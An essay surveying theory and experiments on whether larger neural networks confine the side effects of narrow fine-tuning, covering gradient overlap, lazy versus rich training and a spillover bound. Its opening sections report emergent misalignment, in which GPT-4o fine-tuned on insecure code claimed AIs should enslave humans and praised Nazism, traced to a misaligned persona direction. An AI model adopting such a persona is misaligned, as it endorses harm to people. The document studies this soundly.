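# Does a larger neural network confine what it learns? Spare capacity and shared abstractions as accounts of scale and interference

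## The two arguments and what each predicts

After a neural network's main training, companies and researchers often train it a little further on one limited kind of data, such as medical questions or code, which is called narrow training. Narrow training can also change how the network behaves on inputs unlike the narrow training data, and any such change is a side effect. Researchers have two accounts of how side effects depend on the network's size. One predicts smaller side effects in a larger network, because it has room to store the new skill beside the old ones. The other predicts side effects that are as large or larger, because a larger network organizes its behavior around general concepts, and narrow training can change a concept that many behaviors depend on.

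### A model trained on insecure code

Much of the current argument goes back to one training run. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, took GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the data consisted of code with a security hole and nothing else: no comment, no warning. The training worked, in that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. But it also answered differently when the researchers asked it about other things, for instance what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of selected questions it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of those answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and some praised Nazi ideology. (The researchers picked the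 questions, so the 20% is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.)

Training on secure code led to no similar misbehavior, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training data explicitly asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues concluded that the misbehavior depends on the intent that the data imply on the assistant's part.

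After a run like this, we can ask whether the model lost abilities it had before and whether its character changed in areas the training never touched. Forgetting is worse performance on what the model could do before. A trait shift is a change in how the model tends to behave, such as becoming malicious. It can happen without the model getting any worse at arithmetic or French. Betley and colleagues found a trait shift called emergent misalignment, in which broadly malicious or harmful behavior appears after training on narrowly harmful data. The word "emergent" implies a claim about size, since in this field it describes behavior found only in sufficiently large or capable models, and they did find the effect stronger in more capable models.

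Research on forgetting has the longer history, and both accounts appear early in it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on one task and then on another. The networks that performed best across the two tasks used dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. In most cases the best network with dropout was also larger than the best one without it, so the researchers suggested that greater capacity might explain most of the resistance to forgetting. When the two tasks had little in common (product reviews and handwritten digits), dropout still helped, but the best network with dropout was usually smaller.

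An example in the same paper points the other way. Someone who knows Spanish and starts on Italian does best to attach the new words to concepts they already have, such as the second person of the verb "to be". A network that learned Italian this way could damage its Spanish by cutting the link between a Spanish word and its concept, or by altering the concept itself. Extra storage is an obvious remedy for the lost link, but a much less obvious one for the altered concept, because the network is supposed to use that concept for both languages.

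### How an update on one input reaches another

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for each input. A large language model has billions of them. If a network has d parameters, any setting of them is a point in a d-dimensional space, and any change is an arrow in that space. A direction is a pattern across many parameters, treated as such an arrow. A pattern across many activations, the internal signals an input produces, can be treated as a direction in the same way.

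The gradient of an output is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter, giving how fast the output would rise if that parameter increased slightly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes training by gradient descent as repeatedly computing the gradient of the error on an example and moving all the parameters a small step against it. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so a step taken for one input generally changes the output on others too.

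How much it moves them follows from a short calculation, which Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, carry out. Let f(x) be a single number that the network outputs for input x, and write ∇f(x) for its gradient. A step that raises f(x) moves the parameters by η∇f(x). To first order, the output on another input x′ then changes by

Δf(x′) ≈ η ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

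The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. A step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′ if the inner product is positive, lowers it if the inner product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the inner product is zero. In actual training, the step also scales with the gap between the network's current output and the target, so an example the network already gets right produces hardly any update.

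Ren gives a small demonstration with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a "4", a network shown a "9" gives more probability to the answer "4", while its answer for a "0" barely changes. The network processes a 9, but not a 0, similarly to a 4, which matches how the digits look to a person.

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. The cosine measures gradient overlap, meaning how closely the parameter changes for two inputs align in direction, and researchers can track it during training. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting under different training methods, reports the cosine between each update and the gradient of the loss on an older task of classifying clothing images. The updates that shifted the outputs on the new task most also tended to point most strongly toward forgetting the old one.

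Interference is the effect, helpful or harmful, that an update made for one task has on another. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call only the harmful effect interference and the helpful one transfer. They define both by the sign of the inner product between the gradients of the two losses, which is positive for transfer and negative for interference. They also point out that weight sharing, the use of overlapping parameters for different examples, raises the potential for both. A designer cannot simply remove the sharing to prevent forgetting, because a network in which training on one input never affected the output for another would be unable to generalize.

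The formula covers one small step, and a training run has many. If the network's internal features barely change over the run (lazy training), the gradients stay about the same and the first-order approximation stays accurate. If the features change substantially (rich training), the overlaps change too, and gradients measured at the start can give wrong predictions. Ren assumes only that the ranking of which inputs an example affects most stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than fully lazy training.

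### Both arguments as claims about the inner product

The inner product is the length of one gradient, times the length of the other, times the cosine of the angle between them. A side effect can be smaller in a larger network only if at least one of the gradients is shorter or the cosine is closer to zero.

Spare capacity is storage that training has not yet used. It depends on both a model's size and how much data the model has seen, so a very large model trained on enough data may have little left. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest current version of the argument. In their simplified model, a network has room for a fixed number of features and keeps the most useful ones, where usefulness is how often a task comes up times how much the feature contributes to it. A small network uses all its room on common tasks and still makes errors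 on them. Those errors keep producing strong gradients, which overwrite what the network has just learned about a rare task. A wider network fits the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become weak and what it learns about the rare task survives until the next example of that task.

This argument is mainly about gradient length, and it does not carry over directly to narrow training. Huang and colleagues study tasks that arrive mixed together, where the dangerous updates come from common tasks that a large network has already mastered. In narrow training, the dangerous updates come from the new data. A network of any size has yet to fit that data, so its gradients are long at first. Spare capacity would have to protect the old behavior through the cosine instead, which would require the new skill to go into parameters that the old behavior hardly uses.

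Harwani and Zheng (2026) found some evidence of that kind in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained small image networks on one set of data and then another, and compared the units most active on each. The overlap between the two groups generally fell as the networks got wider. This comparison used activations rather than gradients, but Charpiat and colleagues show how the two are related. In a simple network, the inner product of the gradients for x and x′ is a weighted sum, over all units, of the unit's activation on x times its activation on x′, so a unit that is inactive on either input adds nothing.

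The other argument starts from shared abstractions, which are internal representations of general concepts that many different behaviors draw on. The most relevant concept for trait shifts is a persona, a character with consistent traits that a language model can represent and speak as. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to get money quickly, the model proposed robbing a bank. The topics have little in common, but the same kind of person might give both answers, and OpenAI traced the effect to a direction in the model's activations that it named a misaligned persona. Betley and colleagues offer the same idea as a hypothesis, that if one internal feature drives many harmful behaviors, training that strengthens it for code strengthens it everywhere.

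Strengthening the persona makes both sabotaged code and criminal advice more likely, so both gradients in the formula have a component along the parameter change that strengthens it. Their inner product is therefore positive, whatever else differs between the two inputs. OpenAI reports that it took 120 examples of secure code to bring a model misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misaligned answers. This is easier to explain if the first training had changed one thing than if it had changed thousands of answers separately.

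### A worked illustration

For illustration, suppose the gradients of two unrelated inputs are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Their cosine is the sum of d products, each about 1/d in size with a random sign. The products mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d, in size. That is about 0.1 when d = 100 and 0.001 when d = 1,000,000.

Now give both gradients a component of size s along one common direction and leave the rest random. The cosine becomes

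s² + (1 − s²) × (a random term of size about 1/√d).

For s = 0.5, the cosine is 0.25, give or take 0.075, at d = 100. At d = 1,000,000 it is still 0.25, give or take less than 0.001. The extra dimensions remove almost all of the accidental overlap but leave the systematic overlap unchanged. If s rises as the network grows, say from 0.5 to 0.7, the cosine rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and the side effect of a step of the same size nearly doubles.

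Many steps widen the difference. Over 6,000 equal steps, accidental overlaps with independent random signs would add up to about 77 times the effect of one step, since 77 is roughly the square root of 6,000. Steps that share a direction all push the same way and add up to 6,000 times. (Real steps get smaller as the network learns the data, so both figures are too high for an actual run.)

Real gradients are not random vectors, and the number of dimensions that matter is probably far below the parameter count. But *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar measured effect for the vectors that networks use to represent features, rather than for gradients. Typical overlaps between these vectors shrink in proportion to √(1/m), where m is the width of the representation. Weakly represented features can have large overlaps that do not shrink as m grows.

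### Room, use and sharing

Discussions of network size and side effects often conflate three claims. One is that a large network has room for the new skill, meaning that some setting of its parameters adds the skill without changing any other behavior. This is easy to believe for very large networks and small amounts of new data.

Training may not use a network's spare capacity, because gradient descent does not search for the least disruptive setting. It follows the gradients of the new examples, and nothing in those examples penalizes changes in the network's behavior elsewhere. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, starts from the common intuition that a network with far more parameters than it needs should absorb a small edit easily. It then proves that, for lazy training with a squared-error loss, a lower limit on the side effect depends on how the gradients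 of the new examples line up with those of the other inputs. Keeping the parameter change small does not remove that limit. One practical way to make training use the spare capacity is replay, which mixes old or self-generated data into the new training. The old inputs then contribute gradients that oppose any step that would worsen the network's outputs on them.

The remaining claim is that larger models share more, so s grows with size, but the shared-abstraction account does not depend on it. If s were constant, a larger model would still turn malicious after training on insecure code, about as readily as a smaller one, while losing fewer unrelated skills by accident. Only the stronger prediction, that larger models turn malicious more readily, requires s to grow or something else to strengthen the push along the common direction. Evidence that large networks have spare capacity, or that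 they use it for facts and skills, has no bearing on whether either happens.

### What each account predicts

The table assumes that models grow while the amount of earlier training data stays the same. Otherwise, the spare-capacity account makes no clear prediction. Harwani and Zheng also trained language models at three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more data. At all three sizes, early training on other material still left the models worse at later English text. "Related" tasks, such as other coding requests, resemble the narrow training data on the surface. "Unrelated" tasks do not, though they may still draw on the same concept.

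| As size grows | Spare capacity | Shared abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Falls | Falls only for abilities that do not use the moved concept |
| Trait shift | Falls, as the new behavior gets storage of its own | Stays level, or rises if larger models share more |
| Related tasks | Falls, but slowly, since these tasks use many of the same parameters | Stays large, and can help or harm |
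| Unrelated tasks | Falls toward zero | Falls toward zero unless the task uses the moved concept |

Related tasks do little to distinguish the two accounts, because both allow for large effects there. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 conference presentation by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports more misaligned answers to inputs that resembled the training data, which is consistent with either account. Unrelated tasks that plausibly involve the same persona are more informative, like the request for quick money after training on bad advice about cars.

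The two accounts can both be true, of different side effects. The inner product is a property of a pair of inputs rather than of a whole model, so training a large model on insecure code could barely affect its knowledge of geography while changing how it answers questions about power. An average over many abilities can hide this difference. Two studies have results that don't fit a simple rule that forgetting falls with size. *CapTrack* (2026), which evaluated how further training affects models' default behavioral preferences as well as their abilities, found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting across most of what it measured, though smaller models did lose more in how they handle citations. *RL's Razor* found that larger models started out better, but that the trade-off between learning a new science task and keeping old skills was the same at every size.

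## Theory of when a wider network forgets less

Researchers who train small image classifiers have also disagreed about whether size reduces forgetting. Most of their experiments vary a network's width, the number of units in each layer. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a wider network's internal features change less when it learns something new.

### Three findings that seemed to conflict

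In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained classifiers on one task after another and measured how far accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to recognize handwritten digits that were rotated further for each new task. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 36.9 percentage points with 32 units per layer and 26.7 points with 2,048. In another experiment, which used photographs, making the network eight times wider reduced the average drop from 37.3 points to 29.4.

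Extra depth did not reduce forgetting in a comparison of two photograph classifiers with between 3.5 and 3.8 million parameters each. The wide one, with 10 layers, lost 29.4 points, while the narrower one, with 28 layers, lost 36.2. This difference is hard to explain if forgetting depends only on how much a network can store.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also proved that capacity cannot be the whole explanation. One-layer and two-layer linear networks can represent exactly the same functions, yet for some pairs of tasks, learning the second task causes no forgetting in the one-layer network and can cause some in the two-layer network. This could happen because the gradient for an input in the one-layer network is the input itself, so training on new inputs at right angles to the old ones cannot change the outputs for the old ones. In the two-layer network, the gradient also depends on the hidden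 activations, which can overlap even when the inputs don't.

They offered three explanations for the benefit of width, all concerning how gradient descent moves the parameters. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular. The gradients were also sparser, so fewer parameters had to change much. Finally, the parameters ended up closer to where the previous task had left them, as lazy training would predict. This distance matters because the old task's loss can rise by at most the distance moved times the steepest slope of that loss within that distance.

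Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. They pretrained networks on about 14 million labeled images, then trained them on five classes of photographs, followed by five others. A vision transformer (an image model built like a language model) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent. Pretrained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, also forgot less as they got larger, but ResNets trained from scratch showed no clear improvement with size. The advantage of pretraining remained when the researchers cut the first task's training short to match accuracies, so it was not just a result of pretrained networks starting out more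 accurate.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The ResNets in this comparison differed in depth, not width, and Mirzadeh and colleagues also found no benefit from depth. The networks trained from scratch also got 15,000 steps on each task, compared with 500 for pretrained networks in the main experiment, which may matter given later results.

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) repeated the width experiments with different training lengths. Wider photograph classifiers forgot less after only a few passes through each task's data, but this benefit disappeared when they were trained to high accuracy on every task. The weights of these networks still changed substantially at widths beyond those in common use, so the networks were not training lazily.

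Wenger and colleagues attributed most of the apparent benefit to undertraining, since a network that never learned a task well has less accuracy to lose. I don't think this explanation fits the earlier numbers.

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' photograph experiment, the wider networks learned each task better, reaching 87.5% accuracy right after training, compared with 81.1% for the narrowest. Forgetting still fell from about 46% to 34% of that accuracy as width increased. The finding about training time holds whether or not forgetting is measured this way.

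Other work did not settle whether wider networks forget less. According to *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025), Guha and Lakshman showed analytically in 2024 that width reduces forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Lee (2024), in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, found that a slim ResNet ended with 54% accuracy across tasks and a wider one of the same depth with 37%. Lee's networks saw each new image only once and replayed some old ones, so low accuracy may reflect slow learning as much as forgetting.

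### How width can stop features from moving

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) explained much of the dispute in *The Importance of Being Lazy* by varying the parameterization, the rules for how the starting weights, output scale and learning rate change as a network gets wider.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a network sums the contributions of N hidden units and that training has to change the output by 1. Under the neural tangent parameterization, the network divides the sum by √N. If each unit shifts by 1/√N in the helpful direction, the sum changes by √N and the output changes by 1. The shift in each unit therefore shrinks as the network widens, from about 1/8 when N = 64 to about 1/64 when N = 4,096. In the limit of infinite width, the features do not move, but the output still changes by 1, which is called lazy training.

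The maximal update parameterization divides the output by a further γ₀√N and raises the learning rate to compensate. Each unit now has to shift by about γ₀, however many units there are. A γ₀ of 1 gives rich training at any width, and training becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches 0.

| | Neural tangent | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|
| Further division of the output | None | γ₀√N |
| Learning rate | η₀ | η₀γ₀²N |
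| Shift of each unit as N grows | Shrinks like 1/√N | Stays near γ₀ |

Size alone therefore does not determine whether a network trains lazily. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, illustrates this with a single finite network that trains lazily or richly depending only on how its output is scaled.

### The kernel across tasks

The previous section used the inner product of two gradients to predict how a step on one input affects another. The table of these inner products for all pairs of inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Graldi and colleagues focus on the entries that pair an input from the old task with one from the new task, which they call the kernel across tasks, K. Let Δ be the target for an input minus the network's current output. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, forgetting grows at the rate

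−Σ Δ(old) × K(old, new) × Δ(new),

where the sum runs over all pairs of old and new inputs. A pair adds to forgetting when the step for the new input pushes the old output further from its target.

Suppose a network already gets an old input right, and its output on a new input has to rise by 1. If K(old, new) stays at a tenth of K(new, new) throughout training, the old output rises by 0.1, and the loss on the old input, which is half the squared error, goes from 0 to 0.005. If the features move during training and the ratio of K(old, new) to K(new, new) averages 0.3 instead, the old output rises by 0.3 and the loss reaches 0.045, nine times as much.

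Features affect K directly because each layer contributes the similarity of the two inputs' activations multiplied by the similarity of their backpropagated error signals. Rich training changes both similarities, so learning the new task can create overlap, whereas lazy training leaves only the overlap that existed when the task began.

### Width with and without feature learning

For their main experiment, Graldi and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. They trained ResNets of different widths on the tasks in order, making five passes through each task's data. Every task had its own output layer, so any forgetting had to come from changes in the layers that the tasks shared. They measured forgetting as the fraction of a task's initial accuracy that was lost, so that a network would not score well just because it had learned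 little. By this measure, a fall from 40% to 30% is worse than a fall from 100% to 80%.

Wider networks forgot less under the neural tangent parameterization, but not under the maximal update parameterization with γ₀ = 1, where the results for the wider networks almost coincided. The added units were the same in both cases, so adding units was not enough by itself to protect the old tasks.

The same split appeared in a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, that learned two tasks made from handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each. The researchers derived equations that describe this network's training at infinite width, and finite networks came closer to the predicted forgetting as they got wider. The calculation takes a lot of computation, so they used only 30 images. This is good evidence that the result isn't limited to narrow networks, but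 not that it holds for realistic amounts of data.

They then varied γ₀. At low values, the features barely moved and the networks forgot little. Past a threshold, feature movement and forgetting rose steeply. But very lazy networks also learned each new task poorly. Final accuracy over all tasks was highest near γ₀ = 0.1, at every width and in both experiments. When the researchers instead trained on all ten classes at once, more feature learning and more width both reduced errors.

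This also explains the effect of training time. When Graldi and colleagues trained networks for longer under the neural tangent parameterization, the features moved further, forgetting rose and the benefit of width shrank. Depth may work similarly, because a deeper network's features move more under both standard parameterizations. With a correction that removes this effect, forgetting stayed about level as depth increased, although Graldi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

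Feature movement does not fully explain how width affects forgetting. Below the threshold, wider networks forgot less even with γ₀ held fixed. Above it, wider ResNets did no better and wider perceptrons forgot more. The relation between width and feature movement did not reverse in the same way, and Graldi and colleagues leave the reason open. They also suggest that the threshold may come partly from their learning rate, which rises with the square of γ₀ and may be too high for rich training.

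*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) also found, in simulations of deep linear networks, that the training regime matters. Reusing old data saves training time, but it hurts once the current task has drifted too far from the earlier ones. Widening the network left this basic trade-off unchanged in lazy training, but the balance changed in rich training because the network could alter its representation.

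### Similar and dissimilar tasks

How much feature learning a network can do without forgetting too much depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues tested this with shuffled digits and a ResNet of width 4,096. They defined similarity as the fraction of pixels left in place, so at 1 all the tasks are identical and at 0 every pixel is shuffled.

With more similar tasks, the features moved less at any given γ₀. The steep rise in forgetting came at a higher γ₀, and the best γ₀ moved toward 1. With dissimilar tasks, the rise came earlier and the best setting was lazier. (A sentence in the paper's introduction gives the opposite direction for the shift, but the experiments, the figures and the conclusion that laziness matters most for dissimilar tasks all agree with the description here.)

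A second experiment used a larger set of photographs and varied the number of classes in each task. Tasks with many classes overlap more in what they require. Greater width reduced forgetting with five tasks of 40 classes, but not with five tasks of two classes. In the 40-class case, the best γ₀ was 1. Past a certain point, more feature learning even reduced forgetting.

The researchers' explanation is that the first large task acts like pretraining. The network learns features that also serve the later tasks, so later training changes them little. Their measurements support this. At high γ₀, the features moved during the first task but hardly any further during later ones. A network can therefore train in the rich regime at first and in the lazy regime afterwards. This would explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw a benefit of size only after pretraining.

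So the spare-capacity argument depends on how the network is trained. Width protects old learning when it keeps the features from changing, or when earlier training has produced features that the new task can use as they are. If the new task changes the shared features, the extra units may give no protection.

### From image classifiers to language models

A language model has already had extensive pretraining before it undergoes narrow training, so the networks with a large first task resemble it more closely than those that learn two classes at a time. But the experiments on pretrained image models usually measured forgetting of the task learned just before the new one. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested retention of the pretraining task itself and found much larger losses. After training on photographs of house numbers, the largest vision transformer fell from 47.7% to 30.2% accuracy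 on the pretraining images, and the smallest from 27.2% to 0.9%. Every ResNet fell below 0.3%. Greater size considerably reduced forgetting in the transformers, but it did not confine the update.

Whether language models train lazily during fine-tuning depends on the task. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) studied models that fill in missing words, using 14 language tasks with small amounts of data. Training was often close to lazy when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The paper's theory explains this by assuming that a very wide pretrained model can already almost solve such a task, so the error signals are small. Narrow training on harmful data may not meet that condition, since it teaches a model to give answers it would otherwise rarely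 give.

Training time and penalties on parameter movement matter too. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves an upper limit on how far the parameters can move from their pretrained values. In ordinary training, the limit grows in proportion to training time. If the loss includes a penalty for moving away, the limit levels off and the model stays closer to its lazy approximation. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse at the new task, much as very low values of γ₀ did in the image classifiers.

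Direct measurements suggest that lazy theory is only roughly right. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compared the kernel of LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, before and after further training on yes-or-no questions. The kernel changed early in training, by an amount that depended on the task. The study therefore uses lazy theory to predict which training choices will work, not as an exact description.

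We also can't assume that language models become lazier as they get wider. Graldi and colleagues treat the default settings of the widely used software library PyTorch as equivalent to the neural tangent parameterization, which might suggest that ordinary large models are lazy. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Under standard settings, theory predicts that feature learning vanishes if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the width N grows. In practice, the best learning rates shrink more slowly, often closer to 1/√N.

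Learning rates that high should make a wide network unstable, and with a squared-error loss they do. Language models use a cross-entropy loss, which depends on the raw outputs only through the probabilities computed from them. Haas and colleagues proved that with this loss the raw outputs can grow without limit while training remains stable and the hidden layers keep learning features. Their experiments with GPT-style language models fit this account, but those models were trained from scratch. Narrow training is shorter and usually uses lower learning rates, so a model could learn richly in pretraining and fairly lazily afterwards.

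The image experiments also measure only forgetting. An image classifier has no persona that could turn malicious, and its accuracy on old classes is weak evidence about trait shifts. Even perfectly lazy training would not rule out such shifts, because it preserves any overlap that pretraining left between the gradients for insecure code and for malicious advice. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem addresses this situation.

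## Theory of why unused parameters do not confine an update

Training a model on a narrow set of inputs can change its answers on other inputs, even when the model has many unused parameters. Awasthi and colleagues proved this for nearly lazy training on a few examples. A three-parameter model is enough to show why.

### A worked example

Let the model be f(x) = θ·x, which multiplies each entry of the input by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose its output on the input (1, 0, 1) is too low by 2. The gradient of the output with respect to θ is the input, so every step of gradient descent on this example moves the parameters along (1, 0, 1). Training stops when the output has risen by 2, which happens when the total update is (1, 0, 1), since 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 2.

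The input (0.5, 1, 0) is outside the training data. The same update raises the output there by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, although no training example required this change.

The model had room to avoid this. The update (0, 0, 2) also raises the output on (1, 0, 1) by 2, and it leaves the output on (0.5, 1, 0) alone, because that input has a zero in the third place. But gradient descent never arrives at (0, 0, 2), which does not lie along (1, 0, 1). Of all the updates that fit the example, it finds the shortest one. The update (1, 0, 1) has a length of about 1.41 and (0, 0, 2) has a length of 2, so a penalty on parameter movement would favor the update with the side effect. (Replay would rule that update out: with the second input in the training data at its old output, gradient descent arrives at an update of length 1.49 that changes nothing there.)

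Suppose we enlarge the model by adding eight entries to each input and eight parameters to go with them. The effect depends on what the new entries contain.

| Eight new entries | Unwanted change on the second input |
|---|---|
| 0 on both inputs | 0.5 |
| 1 on the training input, 0 on the other | 0.1 |
| 1 on both inputs | 1.7 |

Parameters that neither input uses have a gradient of zero on both, so adding a million of them would not change the side effect. New parameters reduce the side effect if they respond to the training input and not to the other one, because the update then fits the example mostly by changing them. If they respond to both, the side effect more than triples. The spare-capacity account is right only if larger models resemble the middle row. The stronger form of the shared-abstraction account predicts the bottom row, at least for inputs that draw on the same concept.

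### The lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues extended this reasoning to nonlinear models. Let θ₀ be the pretrained parameters and θ̂ the parameters after training on m examples.

The fine-tuning tangent space consists of all linear combinations of the gradients at those m examples. In the worked example, it is the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1). If the model outputs k numbers for each input, the space has at most mk dimensions.

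The population tangent kernel describes the inputs on which we want to measure side effects. For a model with one output, it is the average over those inputs,

K = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

which is a table with a row and a column for each parameter. (The kernel in the previous section had an entry for each pair of inputs instead.) If v is a direction of length 1, then vᵀKv is the average squared rate at which the outputs on those inputs change as the parameters move along v.

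The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the square root of the smallest value that vᵀKv takes for any direction v of length 1 in the tangent space. If γ is above zero, every direction that lazy training can take also changes outputs elsewhere. The spillover loss measures how much they change:

Spill = ½ E[(f(x; θ̂) − f(x; θ₀))²].

The theorem puts a lower limit on it:

Spill ≥ c × (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)².

Here r₀ is the list of errors on the training examples before training, ‖r₀‖ is its length, c is a fixed constant, and σ is the most that a parameter change of length 1 can alter the outputs on the training examples. Doubling either the required edit or the overlap quadruples the guaranteed spillover. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only through γ and σ.

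For a linear model, each step of gradient descent is a combination of the gradients at the training examples, so the total update Δ lies in the tangent space. The update must change the training outputs by ‖r₀‖ and can change them by at most σ‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r₀‖/σ. The spillover equals ½ΔᵀKΔ, which is at least ½γ²‖Δ‖² by the definition of γ. Combining these inequalities gives the bound with c = ½.

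In the worked example, γ² is 0.125, ‖r₀‖ is 2 and σ is √2, so the bound is ½ × 0.125 × 4/2 = 0.125. The actual spillover is ½ × 0.5², also 0.125. The two agree because the tangent space has only one direction.

In a nonlinear model, the gradients change direction as the parameters move, so part of the update leaves the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues showed that this part is at most proportional to the square of the initial error, while the part inside the space is at least proportional to the error itself. If the initial error is small enough, the part inside dominates and a bound of the same form holds. Proofs about lazy training usually use the small parameter movement to show that training succeeds. Here it shows that the update cannot avoid directions that affect other inputs.

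### What predicted spillover in experiments

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a single attention layer followed by a small network. The inputs were short sequences of 80-number vectors from two populations, A and B. Each population lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and they varied how many of the six dimensions the two subspaces shared. They pretrained each model on both populations, changed the target outputs for a few inputs from A, trained on those inputs, and measured how much the outputs for B changed.

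With 32 training examples, the average squared change on B in the linear model rose from 0.003 when the subspaces shared no dimensions to 0.156 when they were identical. In the attention model, it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. The measured tangent-space overlap also rose.

Distance between inputs can't explain this increase. The inputs from A and B were independent and had a mean of zero, so the average squared distance between them was the same at every setting.

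The researchers also tested the effect of distance by making the inputs in B larger while keeping their mean fixed. Spillover grew as B moved further from the training inputs, which refutes the idea that distant inputs are safe. However, this result was somewhat expected, because a larger input to a linear model also has a larger gradient. The outputs on B would have grown at the same rate as the changes to them.

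Small parameter movement did not prevent spillover either. When the researchers penalized movement away from the pretrained parameters, the attention model's parameters moved much less, but high overlap still went with high spillover. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose parameters have moved about equally far can differ widely in how well they still generalize. Many methods for stabilizing training only slowed the models' progress along the same curve relating broad performance to performance on the narrow task.

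These experiments used 50 steps of Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, whereas the theorem assumes plain gradient descent. The match between theory and experiment is therefore encouraging but indirect. The experiments also tested only one size of each kind of model.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models are trained with cross-entropy. It also assumes a small initial error, which may not hold for narrow training on harmful data.

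The number of examples is a bigger obstacle. The overlap depends on the direction in the tangent space that disturbs other outputs least. More examples add directions, so this minimum can only stay level or fall, and Awasthi and colleagues note that the bound weakens as the training set grows. Their experiments used between 8 and 100 examples, while the insecure-code run used 6,000. The theorem also assumes that mk is far smaller than the number of parameters, but a language model outputs a score for every possible token at every position. With 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, mk would be 60 billion, which is more than the number of parameters in many models.

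The side effect can be large even when the lower bound is weak. The actual spillover depends on the update's direction, and thousands of examples that all push the same way can produce an update far from the worst direction. So the theorem explains how a small edit can spread, but it can't be used to predict how badly a model will behave after training on insecure code. The spillover loss also counts all changes alike, whether they are harmful, helpful or of no practical importance.

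The theorem leaves open how overlap changes with model size, although the linear case shows that it could go either way. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all d dimensions. For a given initial error, the guaranteed spillover is then proportional to 1/d, so it falls by a factor of 100 when d goes from 100 to 10,000. If all the inputs instead vary in the same 50 dimensions, it is proportional to 1/50 however many other dimensions there are. (Both figures assume that the number of examples is much smaller than the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary.)

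Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result about safety training in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If an update pointed in a random direction among n parameters, the expected damage to a safety behavior would be proportional to the average sensitivity of that behavior per parameter. If the total sensitivity were fixed, the expected damage would be proportional to 1/n. This is the most favorable form of the spare-capacity argument, but Springer and colleagues think it fails because real updates are not random and the sensitive directions change during training.

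### When the linear picture holds in language models

The theorem depends on training being nearly linear. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how long this lasts in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They taught the models new facts using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. For each old fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. They counted a fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero.

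A linear model of training was built by nudging the parameters along eight directions and measuring how each margin responded. At a low learning rate, these responses predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. The predictions were about as accurate in the smallest model as in the largest.

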